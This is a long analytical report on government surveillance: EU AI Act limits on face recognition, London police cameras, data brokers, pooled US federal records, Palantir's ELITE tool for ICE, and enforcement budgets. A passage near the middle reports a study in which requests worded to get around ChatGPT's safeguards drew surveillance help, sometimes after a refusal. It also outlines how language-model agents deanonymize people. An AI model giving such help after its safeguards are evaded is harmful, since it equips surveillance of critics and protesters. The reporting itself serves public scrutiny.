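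The bans have hardly been tested. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after they took effect, found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) explained that the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2026, and that countries were still choosing the authorities to enforce them. People could already invoke the bans in national courts. Most governments told the Commission they saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because they had no experience of applying it.

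### Hungary and France

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law, aimed at Pride marches, outlawing public events that breach the country's ban on showing homosexuality to minors. The law set fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended.

If police used live facial recognition to identify people at a banned march, they would plainly break the AI Act, because attending one is not among the serious crimes the Act lists. The definition of "live" includes short delays, so police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. But officers who took photographs and searched them days later would have a much better argument that the ban didn't apply. They would then be bound only by the older directive and the rules for recorded footage, which do not yet apply. *Glukhin* is a closer precedent, since it also involved a peaceful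 demonstrator and a petty offence, but the judgment came almost four years after his arrest.

Budapest's Pride went ahead in June 2025 with the city council's support, and organisers estimated that more than 100,000 people came despite the threat of face recognition. Police announced in July that they would not pursue those who had attended, although prosecutors later charged the mayor over organising the march. The threat may have deterred more people in small towns, where organisers cannot count on a large crowd or a supportive mayor.

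A government can stay outside the AI Act's ban on identifying people by using a different kind of surveillance software, as France did. A law passed for the 2024 Olympics forbade face recognition but let police and transport operators test software that scans camera footage for events such as an abandoned bag, a fallen person or a crowd surge. The case for such software is reasonable, because no one can watch thousands of screens and a crush can kill people within minutes. An official evaluation found that it worked much better for some tasks than others.

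The trial was due to end in March 2025. The French Parliament extended it to the end of 2027 in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. Legislators then added the extension to the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

French police also search recorded images for faces, a practice the Olympic law did not regulate. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a newsletter digest, links to an October report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. These searches may well be lawful. The Act requires police to get approval each time they scan a crowd live, but its rules for searching recorded images of the same crowd the next day have been postponed.

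### Live face recognition in London

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act doesn't bind its police, but the Convention does. By the Metropolitan Police's own count, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, which led to 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, and eight of them involved Black people. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces scanned, but about one in every 200 alerts, which is the more relevant rate for someone the system flags. Ten errors are too few to show whether the software is biased.

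A six-month trial of live facial recognition cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passers-by, or about one for every 2,700. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) adds that one of those arrested, a registered sex offender, was jailed for two years.

In February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge mistakenly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's September 2024 policy, arguing that it still gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and against whom.

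The High Court dismissed the case on 21 April 2026. According to the judges' summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (High Court of Justice, 2026), the policy allows only three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be nearby. The policy also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to approve each deployment after weighing its effect on rights, including the right to protest. The judges found these rules very different from those in *Bridges*.

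The ruling is narrow. The claimants did not argue that the scans were disproportionate or bring a separate discrimination claim, so the court did not decide either question. It also refused expert evidence on how much of London the cameras could cover, because the issue was whether the written rules were clear enough. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants intended to appeal.

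The EU's AI Act would prohibit London's police from using live facial recognition at crime hotspots unless they were looking for a particular person covered by one of its exceptions and had approval from outside the force. The force approves its own deployments under a policy it wrote and can change, though a court could strike down looser rules.

The Home Office consulted on a dedicated law between December 2025 and February 2026, asking among other things how serious an offence should be to justify using face recognition and who should oversee the police. In June Big Brother Watch was still urging the force to stop until Parliament had legislated. Since then the government has announced more deployments in Westminster and Croydon, and police planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported on 20 November that 100 officers were testing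 handheld face recognition, and objected that it lets them scan people without consent. The trial will last six months, according to Privacy International (2026). The High Court did not consider handheld scans, which are more like Mobile Fortify's than like those of a camera looking for people on a list.

### Governments that want a way out

Under these rules, a government that obeys its courts can still search recordings instead of live video, declare a purpose to be national security, or let police write a clearer policy. These options all have some limits, since a French or Hungarian search must still satisfy the Convention. But enforcing the limits usually depends on someone discovering the surveillance and litigating for years. Police can also use the technology without disclosing it. French officers used video-analysis software for years without making the legally required declarations,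 until journalists exposed the practice in 2023.

Police depend on suppliers, so regulating the tool creates an obstacle that a warrant rule does not. Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies will find it profitable to build a separate version only for national security, and a company selling across Europe has more to lose from breaking the AI Act than a single police force does. However, each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined under the Act.

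The two European courts differ greatly in their power over a government that refuses to obey. When Glukhin won his case in Strasbourg, Russia had already been expelled from the Convention system and had passed a law refusing to carry out the court's new judgments. The EU can collect fines by withholding funds. In 2024 its Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for defying an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from EU funds due to Hungary.

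## Language models and pooled government data, 2023 to 2026

European police must also follow data protection law, which limits how they may reuse information collected for another purpose. The United States has no general law of this kind. Companies can sell most of what they know about their customers, and federal agencies can share records with each other under exceptions to the Privacy Act. For decades this mattered less because people had to read the records themselves.

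### From a record to an arrest

Turning stored records into arrests takes five steps. Computers have long helped with most of them, but older software needed data organized into fixed fields, such as a birth date in a column for birth dates.

| Step | What staff did before | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gather records | Requested files from each agency or company | Makes it worth collecting text that nobody had time to read |
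| Link records to one person | Matched names and ID numbers, and checked near-matches by hand | Uses context, such as a misspelt name beside the right employer |
| Extract facts from free text | Read reports, warrants and tips one at a time | Reads thousands, in many languages, and fills in a form for each |
| Score and rank people | Applied simple rules or an officer's judgement | Takes account of details that don't fit a rule, and writes a summary |
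| Send officers | Planned visits from case files | Little, since officers still have to go |

Mistakes accumulate across the steps. Suppose that linking, extraction, ranking and the visit each go right 95 percent of the time, and that the errors are independent. All four would then go right about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). On a list of 10,000 people, about 1,850 would have at least one mistake in their case. If each step were 99 percent reliable, about 400 would.

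In practice, errors at different steps overlap somewhat, which reduces the total number of wrong results. An officer who checks the original documents can catch many of the remaining errors, but one who sees only a name, a photograph and a score can't tell which step went wrong.

### Records for sale

Data brokers collect and sell personal information from phone apps, shops, credit applications and public registers. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how records of utility connections reach ICE through brokers such as Thomson Reuters. Hendrix cites Georgetown researchers who found that fear of this sharing kept some people from enrolling in healthcare, reporting crimes or connecting their homes to utilities.

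In June 2023 ODNI released a report by outside advisers on the data that intelligence agencies buy. The advisers found that the data was valuable, but as sensitive as information that agencies normally need legal authority to collect. They recommended that the agencies start to catalogue what they had.

Agencies say they need no warrant to buy data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring one. In *Carpenter*, the government forced a phone company to hand over records, whereas a broker sells willingly to almost anyone. On this view, it would be odd if an advertiser or a foreign spy could buy a dataset that the FBI could not.

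*Chatrie*, the 2026 geofence ruling, weakens this position but does not refute it. The majority objected to what location data reveal, which is the same whether police demand the data or buy them. A company's consent is also not always enough, since the Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. Justice Gorsuch's theory that the data belong to the user would hurt the agencies more, because a company holding a user's property has no right to sell it.

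Agencies have reasonable arguments for buying data from brokers. The data usually come without names, and the user may have accepted a notice that permitted the sale. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases, and a test case is hard to bring because agencies seldom notify the people whose data they buy.

The remaining check is the agencies' own rules, which have not worked very well. The DHS inspector general reported in 2023 that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had all broken privacy rules when they used location data from brokers, and that one employee had apparently used it to track coworkers. ICE then stopped using the data. *Mission Creep* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the agency had again acquired systems that track the movements of large groups of people.

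The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required police and intelligence agencies to get a court order before buying data that they would need a court order to demand. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. President Biden's administration opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could have gone on buying the same data. That is a good argument for restricting data brokers, but a weaker one for letting police buy from them, because foreign governments can't arrest people in the United States. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases.

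### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, and to seek the data of state programmes that receive federal money. The stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, which separate databases do make harder to detect. Congress's auditors had estimated that the government made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year, and had long urged agencies to share data such as death records. But the same pooled records are useful for finding people, and immigration agencies soon wanted them. Here is how the main disputes stood by the autumn of 2026:

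| Records | Who wanted them | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security files | DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team | Supreme Court allowed access during the lawsuit (June 2025) |
| Taxpayers' addresses | ICE | Appeals court upheld a block (September 2026) |
| Medicaid files, on people with low incomes | ICE | Judge allowed basic details on some people but not health records (December 2025) |
| State voter rolls | DHS and the Justice Department | Judge blocked checks against federal databases (October 2026) |

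The challengers had the most success in the tax case. Congress had tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, after Watergate. The law lets an agency obtain some information for a criminal investigation, but the agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, so it cannot use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to find addresses. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help ICE investigate people for the crime of staying after a removal order. ICE asked about some 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses.

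Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the arrangement that November, when ICE had already held the addresses for three months. She later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times, sometimes by answering requests in which ICE had entered random numbers as the ZIP code. On 8 September 2026, a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld the block (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The panel decided that the challengers had standing and that the deal was probably illegal, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

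Suits under the Privacy Act have had less success, because its exceptions are broad. One exception lets officials within an agency see records they need for their duties. A judge in Maryland found that DOGE had not shown why it needed the Social Security records of nearly everyone in the country, but the Supreme Court lifted her order in a short ruling, with three justices dissenting. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unapproved outside server. One staff member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to check voter rolls.

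The Privacy Act also does little to protect many of the people ICE is looking for, because they are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Immigration law requires agencies to share what they know about the identity and location of non-citizens, which is largely why the judge in the Medicaid case let ICE have addresses.

Voter rolls are mostly records of citizens. In October, Knutson (2026) reported in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* that ICE had given voter data to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which was preparing to load them into a tool it had built for the agency. A Democratic election lawyer founded his outlet, Democracy Docket, but he bases the report on internal government documents. Paro (2026) reports in *This Week in Palantalk* that voting and privacy groups sued that month to make DHS delete voter records it had collected from at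 least 47 states. The Justice Department has asked a court to let it continue the checks that a judge blocked on 9 October.

### ELITE

Palantir's best-documented tool for finding people is ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed it in January 2026 from internal ICE material, and the site later published a version of the user guide. Officers see a map with possible deportation targets marked as pins. Selecting a pin opens a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address. ELITE also shows the agency that supplied the address and a "confidence score" for whether the address is current. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid.

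An ICE official explained under oath how officers use the map, in an Oregon case brought by a woman whom agents had pulled from a van in Woodburn. In the extract of the testimony in *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), the official compared ELITE to Google Maps and said officers would go to a "more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and a 10 percent chance that the person lived there.

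If an apartment block has 40 pins, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, officers can expect to find about four of the 40 people, and the chance of finding at least one is over 98 percent. They therefore have strong reason to expect at least one of them to be there, but only weak reason to suspect any particular person who answers a door. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that police need probable cause for each person they search, and that being in a suspicious place is not enough. Skinner quotes Palantir as warning that ELITE is not for mass prioritisation of locations, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony.

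DHS describes a much more modest use in its inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. It reports that ICE has used commercial language models since June 2025 to extract addresses from the often messy text of rap sheets and warrants, and that officers review the results. This is a sensible use of the technology, and more accurate addresses may keep officers from entering the wrong home.

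Both accounts could be accurate if the department is describing only the part of ELITE that uses a language model and treating the map, the dossiers and the scores as ordinary software. But the user guide, in a passage reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets", which seems to go beyond cleaning up addresses.

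The description matters because of a 2025 White House memo on government AI, which requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects and monitor them. Law enforcement uses count as high-impact by default, but officials can decide otherwise if the output is not a "principal basis" for decisions that affect someone's rights or safety. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact. Hendrix counts 49 such decisions among the 238 uses in the department's inventory, and 55 uses that the department does class as high-impact. Hendrix also finds that more than 80 percent of the fields on managing risk are empty.

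DHS has a fair case when officers are looking for a named person, since the address only tells them where to go. When officers choose a neighbourhood from the pins on the map, the map largely determines who will meet an immigration agent that day, including the neighbours. Classifying a tool as high-impact does not guarantee that it will be used with care either. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE was already using the face-scanning app Mobile Fortify although it had not finished an impact assessment or set up an appeals process.

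ICE never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, a Palantir app, according to Loftus (2026) in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*. Five ICE officers told him that the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. ICE had quickly added more than 12,000 employees, and one officer hired then said that new staff could open ELITE before passing their background checks. Neither the department nor Palantir answered his questions.

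Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, ask whether ELITE also breaks a 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act on computer matching, which requires a written agreement between agencies and a chance for people to contest a match before anyone acts on it. They concede that the public record can't settle this. The claim looks doubtful to me because the amendment's text mainly covers matches that check people's eligibility for benefits. Their question about court is more promising, because a person ICE arrests may need to know what led officers to the address, and the Oregon testimony shows that lawyers can find out if a judge lets them ask.

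### ImmigrationOS, scores and tips

ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a larger system, ImmigrationOS, in April 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists its three functions:

- helping officers choose and arrest people whom the government gives priority, such as violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed visas
- tracking people who leave the country by themselves, in "near real-time"
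- making deportations more efficient to organise.

ICE bought the system without competitive bids, citing urgency and Palantir's unique ability to deliver it. The claim of unique ability is plausible because Palantir had run ICE's case-management software for years. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues object that an agency's dependence on one supplier shouldn't justify depending on it more. They also found no clear public account of whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS or a separate product.

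ICE also uses a model called the Hurricane Score, which dates from the Biden administration, to estimate how likely immigrants under supervision are to miss check-ins. Officers may consider the score when deciding how closely to monitor someone.

Language models also sort tips from the public. The DHS inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* states that since May 2025 a model has written an English summary of each web tip, whatever its language, and suggested a category from a fixed list. This lets analysts reach urgent tips sooner. DHS doesn't regard this use as high-impact. A person still reads the tips, but a wrong category could delay the review of a serious tip or make one sent out of a grudge against a neighbour look like a lead.

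The last step still depends on people, and ICE has found ways to recruit more of them. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that the agency pays contractors bonuses for locating people. YAC News is a little-known outlet. Such bonuses would reward contractors more for finding someone than for checking whether the record was right.

### What experiments show

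Documents about ELITE show what ICE bought, but not how well language models can find people. Two 2026 studies measured this using public information.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify the person behind an anonymous account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and handles. The agent got a summary of each person's posts and could search the web. It correctly named 226 people (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

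Bankston and Soltani put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour. At that rate, even a two-hour manual search would cost $100, at least 25 times as much. That difference is well beyond the tenfold drop in cost that their proposed test requires.

The researchers then built a system in four stages to see what made it work:

1. **Extract.** A model turns each person's posts into a short profile.
2. **Search.** Software finds the profiles most similar to it in meaning.
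3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score, and keeps only matches above a chosen level.

The researchers used the system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45 percent of the people. It found 4 percent without the reasoning stage, and an older statistical method found 0.1 percent. The share found fell slowly as the pool grew. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of answers were right, the system found 68 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. The researchers project about 27 percent for a pool of 100 million, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

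These results probably overstate the danger to careful people because, as the researchers point out, someone who links an account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. How much people write also seems to matter a lot. In a separate test on Reddit film discussions, the system found 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

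In the main tests, every search also had a right answer in the pool. If an agency searches for someone who isn't in the pool, it can get only wrong answers or none, as with a face search.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that started with a person's name and their employer or university, then searched public sources to build a profile. More than 90 percent of the facts in the profile were correct, and it took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The agent combined details that were harmless separately. For example, a post about a first paper, a remark about food near campus and a public list of accepted papers could together identify an anonymous author.

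Both studies tested agents that the researchers had built, whereas *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* examined what help an ordinary person can get from a consumer chatbot. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance, half in plain language and half worded to get around its safeguards. It gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones. One plain request produced a program that silently logged a Telegram chat group and ranked its ten most influential members. Sometimes ChatGPT refused and then gave much of the help anyway. When asked about suppressing protest, it declined to help anyone "neutralise" dissidents, then described how a government could identify organisers and forecast demonstrations.

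One person judged all the answers, although two AI models used as a check mostly agreed. The researchers chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would help with requests in general. They also didn't compare its answers with what a web search would find. DHS, which can hire Palantir, gains little from this sort of advice, but a small police force or a poor government might gain more.

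### Protesters

Hubbard, of the American Immigration Council, a group that supports immigrants, argues that the government now uses these tools on citizens as well as immigrants. He reports that in Minnesota, ICE used systems that analyse social media and crowd movements, which their makers market for use at protests. Agents also had instructions to collect protesters' personal details, and they collected Alex Pretti's days before border officers shot him. DHS says the wider surveillance serves efficiency and national security. ICE has not said whom it targets with the crowd-tracking systems.

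The sharpest dispute is over lists of people who film or interfere with federal officers. In January 2026 an agent in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she was now in a database and "considered a domestic terrorist". DHS denied running any database of domestic terrorists, but said it monitors threats to its officers and refers threats, assaults and obstruction to law enforcement. That same month Tom Homan, the White House border adviser, had said he wanted a database of people arrested for interfering with officers.

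The denial doesn't rule out a file of protesters' photographs and license plates kept under another name. The Privacy Act limits records of First Amendment activity but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement work, so a court would have to decide whether officers may investigate someone for filming an agent.

Ahmed (2026), in *'Domestic Terrorism'*, reports that Palantir researched protest prediction for the US Army before it agreed to build ICE's data platform. He asks whether the company's tools now target dissent. The public documents on ELITE don't show that they do.

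The government's efforts to identify critics online are better documented. According to The New York Times, by February 2026 DHS had sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas for the details of accounts that criticised ICE or reported where its agents were. These subpoenas need no judge's approval. The department said it needed the information to protect its officers. Some companies warned the users, and the department withdrew several of the subpoenas when users went to court.

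If an agency could identify the same people by running a language model over their public posts, it would not need a subpoena, and no company could warn them. The closest tool in the DHS inventory belongs to CBP and searches social media to suggest phone numbers, email addresses and other accounts that may belong to a person. An analyst then checks the suggestions. No public evidence shows that CBP has used the tool to identify anonymous critics.

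## Enforcement money outside the yearly budget, 2025 and 2026

Congress can normally ask about tools like that one each year before it funds them again. Since July 2025, ICE and CBP have received most of their new money through laws that bypass this yearly review.

The Brennan Center's *ICE and Customs and Border Protection Budgets to Exceed $200 Billion* (2026) quotes James Madison, who called the spending power "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives. Most agencies get money one year at a time, so they have to go back to Congress and justify how they used it.

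### What a yearly bill can demand

Yearly spending bills contain many small conditions. A DHS spending bill for 2026 in the U.S. Congress withheld $5 million from the secretary's office until the department answered every written question left over from its budget hearings. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Mark* (2026), a draft of the next year's bill, would require a monthly report on the department's spending and staffing. According to the American Immigration Council's *What's in the Secure America Act?* (2026), yearly bills have also restricted the detention of pregnant women, limited what ICE can learn from the programme that shelters migrant children, and required ICE to let members of Congress into detention centres.

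Yearly spending bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so the minority party can withhold its votes until it gets something in return. A reconciliation law needs only a simple majority, but everything in it must relate to the budget, which makes it hard to use for rules about how agents behave. It also usually comes without the committee reports and explanatory statements in which Congress tells an agency what it wants.

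Federal Budget IQ's *Reconciliation 2.0 Crosses the Finish Line* points out that Democrats first used reconciliation to pay for the kinds of programmes that yearly bills normally fund, in 2021 and again in 2022. Sam Bagenstos, the top lawyer in President Biden's budget office in 2021, told Michigan Public that he could think of nothing close to the ICE money, which came with "few if any strings". He is hardly neutral, but the text of the laws mostly supports him.

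### The two laws

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025 and the Secure America Act on 10 June 2026. The agencies can use money from both until 30 September 2029. The 2025 figures below come from Representative Lauren Underwood (2025), *DHS-Related Provisions in Public Law 119-21*.

| Recipient | July 2025 | June 2026 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | $74.9 billion | $38.5 billion | $113.4 billion |
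| CBP | $64.7 billion | $26.0 billion | $90.7 billion |
| DHS in general, including payments to states | $22.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $27.1 billion |

The 2025 law set aside $45 billion for immigration detention and $46.6 billion for the border wall and related barriers. ICE planned to use its share to hire 14,593 people, including 10,000 deportation officers.

After the killings of Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026, Democrats refused to vote for more ICE and Border Patrol money without limits on how agents work. Congress funded the rest of the Department of Homeland Security in April. Republicans then passed the second law, the Secure America Act, on their own, by 52 votes to 47 in the Senate and 214 to 212 in the House.

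The 2025 money had already weakened the Democrats' position, because ICE and CBP could largely keep operating without a yearly funding bill. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, one of seven House Democrats who voted for DHS funding in January, had argued that a shutdown would hurt other agencies and leave ICE running (Rahman and Castro, 2026, *Six Democrats who voted to fund ICE hold off Republicans to win*).

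DHS also had a $10 billion fund for supporting its border mission. By April the department had spent nearly 86 percent of it, mostly on paying airport security staff during the shutdown. It is hard to see airport screening as border support, so the department may also read the wording of the new $5 billion general fund loosely.

### Why the totals differ

Analysts have published totals from $113 billion to $261 billion, and most of them are right about what they count.

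| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $113 billion | ICE alone, both laws |
| $170.7 billion | Immigration and border enforcement in the 2025 law |
| $191 billion | Everything the 2025 law gave DHS |
| $240 billion | The $170.7 billion plus the 2026 law |
| $261 billion | The $191 billion plus the 2026 law |

The American Immigration Council (2025) counted $170.7 billion for DHS enforcement and the Defense Department's work at the border. Underwood's $191 billion includes $24.6 billion for the Coast Guard, much of it for ships. Subtracting the Coast Guard money and adding $1 billion for the Defense Department brings her figure to $167.4 billion. The remaining $3.3 billion gap is probably the Justice Department's money for immigration judges and prosecutions, since the law provided about that much.

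FWD.us' *DHS Funding for Immigration Enforcement*, from a group that campaigns against the spending, describes the full $261 billion as a windfall for enforcement. That is an overstatement, because the total includes money for other things, such as icebreakers. American Action Forum's *The Senate's $70 Billion Reconciliation Package* shows that the Senate passed $69.5 billion in the 2026 law, and that the $71.7 billion reported in some accounts comes from an earlier draft, which included $1 billion for the Secret Service.

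### How much of it is surveillance

Three advocacy groups, Mijente, Just Futures Law and Surveillance Resistance Lab, added up the contracts that ICE and CBP gave 11 surveillance technology companies. Akram-Boshar reports the groups' totals as just over $310 million in 2025, double the year before, and $513 million in 2026. Palantir's contracts with ICE were worth $81 million in 2025 and $97 million in 2026.

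The two laws gave ICE and CBP $204 billion for about four and a quarter years, or $48 billion a year if the agencies spent it evenly. One year of contracts, at $513 million, comes to about 1.1 percent of that yearly amount. The contracts equal 0.25 percent of the full $204 billion, but that compares one year of contracts with several years of money. Including the agencies' regular budgets would bring the share below 1.1 percent, and some of the contracts were probably paid for out of those budgets.

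This share covers only eleven companies, so the true share is higher. The 2025 law includes about $2.65 billion for border surveillance technology such as towers and ground sensors, $613 million for a system that checks travellers' biometrics as they enter and leave, and $700 million for ICE's information technology. Together these come to just under 3 percent of what that law gave ICE and CBP, even counting all of the ICE technology money, though much of ICE's computing isn't surveillance. The Brennan Center estimates, without giving dates, that DHS has spent more than $2 billion on tracking technologies, which would be about 1 percent of the two laws' money for ICE and CBP.

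Some articles treat ICE's entire budget as surveillance money. ConsumerAffairs' *ICE is watching you, and spending billions doing so* puts the agency's 2025 budget at $28.7 billion, which seems to combine the regular budget of about $10 billion with a quarter of the $75 billion from the 2025 law. Most of the $75 billion is for detention and deportation, and ICE planned to use only $1.7 billion of it in fiscal 2025, according to its *OBBBA Estimated Obligations by Fiscal Year*.

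The laws do not cap surveillance spending, however. The 2026 law puts information technology in a $31.1 billion category with hiring, transport and vehicles, with no separate amount for it. One of its few conditions on technology is that border surveillance towers must have been tested and be able to work autonomously, which in effect requires them to use AI.

### What the rest buys

ICE's spending plan for its operating money from the 2025 law shows where most of it goes:

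| Purpose | Planned | Share of $58.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Detention | $29.4 billion | 51% |
| Transport and removal | $15.1 billion | 26% |
| Hiring and training | $8.5 billion | 15% |
| Information technology | $0.15 billion | 0.3% |

Software costs far less than buildings and staff. ICE renewed a contract for phone-unlocking tools from Cellebrite for $11 million and signed another with a competitor for $3 million, according to EFF. In Minnesota, DHS paid the prison company CoreCivic $495.6 million for a prison that had been closed since 2010 and that the county had valued at under $15 million. *It's Miller Time, and ICE Has a $113 Billion Bar Tab* (Trickler-McNulty, 2026) adds that CoreCivic had earlier offered the prison to the state for $75 million, including upgrades. The prison cost DHS nearly as much as all the 2026 contracts with the 11 technology companies.

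The spending fits the pattern in Xinjiang, where the security force grew along with the software. A tool that produces ten thousand addresses is of limited use to an agency that can visit only a thousand, and ICE officials want both more staff and better software. At a trade show in May, Matt Elliston, an ICE assistant director, said he had "a shopping list" for the new money, which included headset displays for officers and data on where people targeted for arrest live.

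The laws also pay for local police to enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements, named after the section of the law that allows them. The number of jurisdictions with agreements rose from 135 at the start of Trump's second term to more than 1,900 by June 2026. FWD.us examined a leaked payment ledger and found that 282 local agencies had deputised 7,514 officers, and that the federal money had doubled some departments' budgets.

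Cutting ICE's budget would limit arrests much more than surveillance, because the software costs so little that the agency could lose half its money and still afford Palantir. To restrain surveillance, Congress would have to set conditions on what the tools may be used for. It usually puts such conditions in the yearly spending bills, but it gave up that option when it moved the money out of them.

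### The case for secure funding

Supporters reply that Democrats had made the yearly process unworkable. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House budget committee, said the 2026 law simply gave ICE and CBP last year's operating budget plus inflation, for three years "so we don't end up here again". That is roughly right for ICE, whose $38.5 billion comes to a little under $12 billion a year over the period the law covers. Congress approved $10.4 billion for 2025 and Trump requested $11.3 billion for 2026, according to Semler's *ICE Budget Set to Triple in 2026*.

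The comparison leaves out the $75 billion that ICE already had. It also assumes that no yearly money will follow. FEDagent's *ICE, CBP Get Nearly $70B Funding Boost Through 2029* reports that a House committee has advanced a 2027 bill with another $10 billion for ICE and $28 billion for CBP.

CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, said that without the new money the agency was struggling to pay its employees correctly and fulfil its contracts. Ira Mehlman of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, told Michigan Public that the increase matched "the size of the task". Senator Jim Banks told Townhall that reconciliation meant Republicans didn't have to accept demands that would have tied officers' hands (*Democrats Went Bold on Immigration Demands. Trump Just Got the Last Laugh*, 2026).

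I find the argument for predictable pay and contracts persuasive, but Congress could provide both without dropping the conditions. It could have approved three years of funding and still required monthly reports. Lisa Murkowski, the only Republican senator to vote against the law, objected that it reduced Congress's ability to put "reasonable checks on immigration policy" under this President and the next.

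### The limits that Congress left out

Democrats had asked for body cameras, independent investigations of abuses, a ban on masks, and a requirement that agents get a judge's warrant before entering homes. Michigan Public's *ICE is now funded through end of Trump's term* (2026) reports that the 2026 law includes none of these, although requiring body cameras had support in both parties. ICE may buy cameras with the money but doesn't have to.

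The money has some limits, but the White House sets them through its budget office, which decides when agencies can use what Congress has approved. OpenOMB's *Procurement, Construction, and Improvements*, a set of the office's spending documents, allows ICE to use one sum only to buy five Boeing 737s and requires it to give the office ten business days' notice of any change of plan. Such controls may prevent waste, but they can't replace conditions set by Congress, because the budget office answers to the same President as ICE.

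### What the new Congress can do

Most of the money will still be unspent when the new Democratic majorities take over in January. ICE had committed about $19.8 billion of its $113 billion by the end of August, less than a fifth, according to an analysis by Kevin McNellis that Trickler-McNulty cites. *White House clears ICE to spend $7 billion* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) reports that in October the White House budget office released about $7 billion for the year to September 2027 and held back another $36.6 billion until October 2027. In November the American Immigration Council estimated that ICE still had $91 billion unspent, according to Raw Story's *Bombshell report points to 'eye-popping' $91 billion ICE 'slush fund'* (2026).

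Taking the money back requires a new law. In January 2026, the Senate rejected Bernie Sanders's proposal to move ICE's $75 billion to Medicaid, though every Democrat and two Republicans supported it. The new majority could try reconciliation, which would avoid the 60-vote rule, but Trump could veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in June that Democrats would have "no ability to defund these agencies" through the next Congress, and he is almost certainly right about a direct vote.

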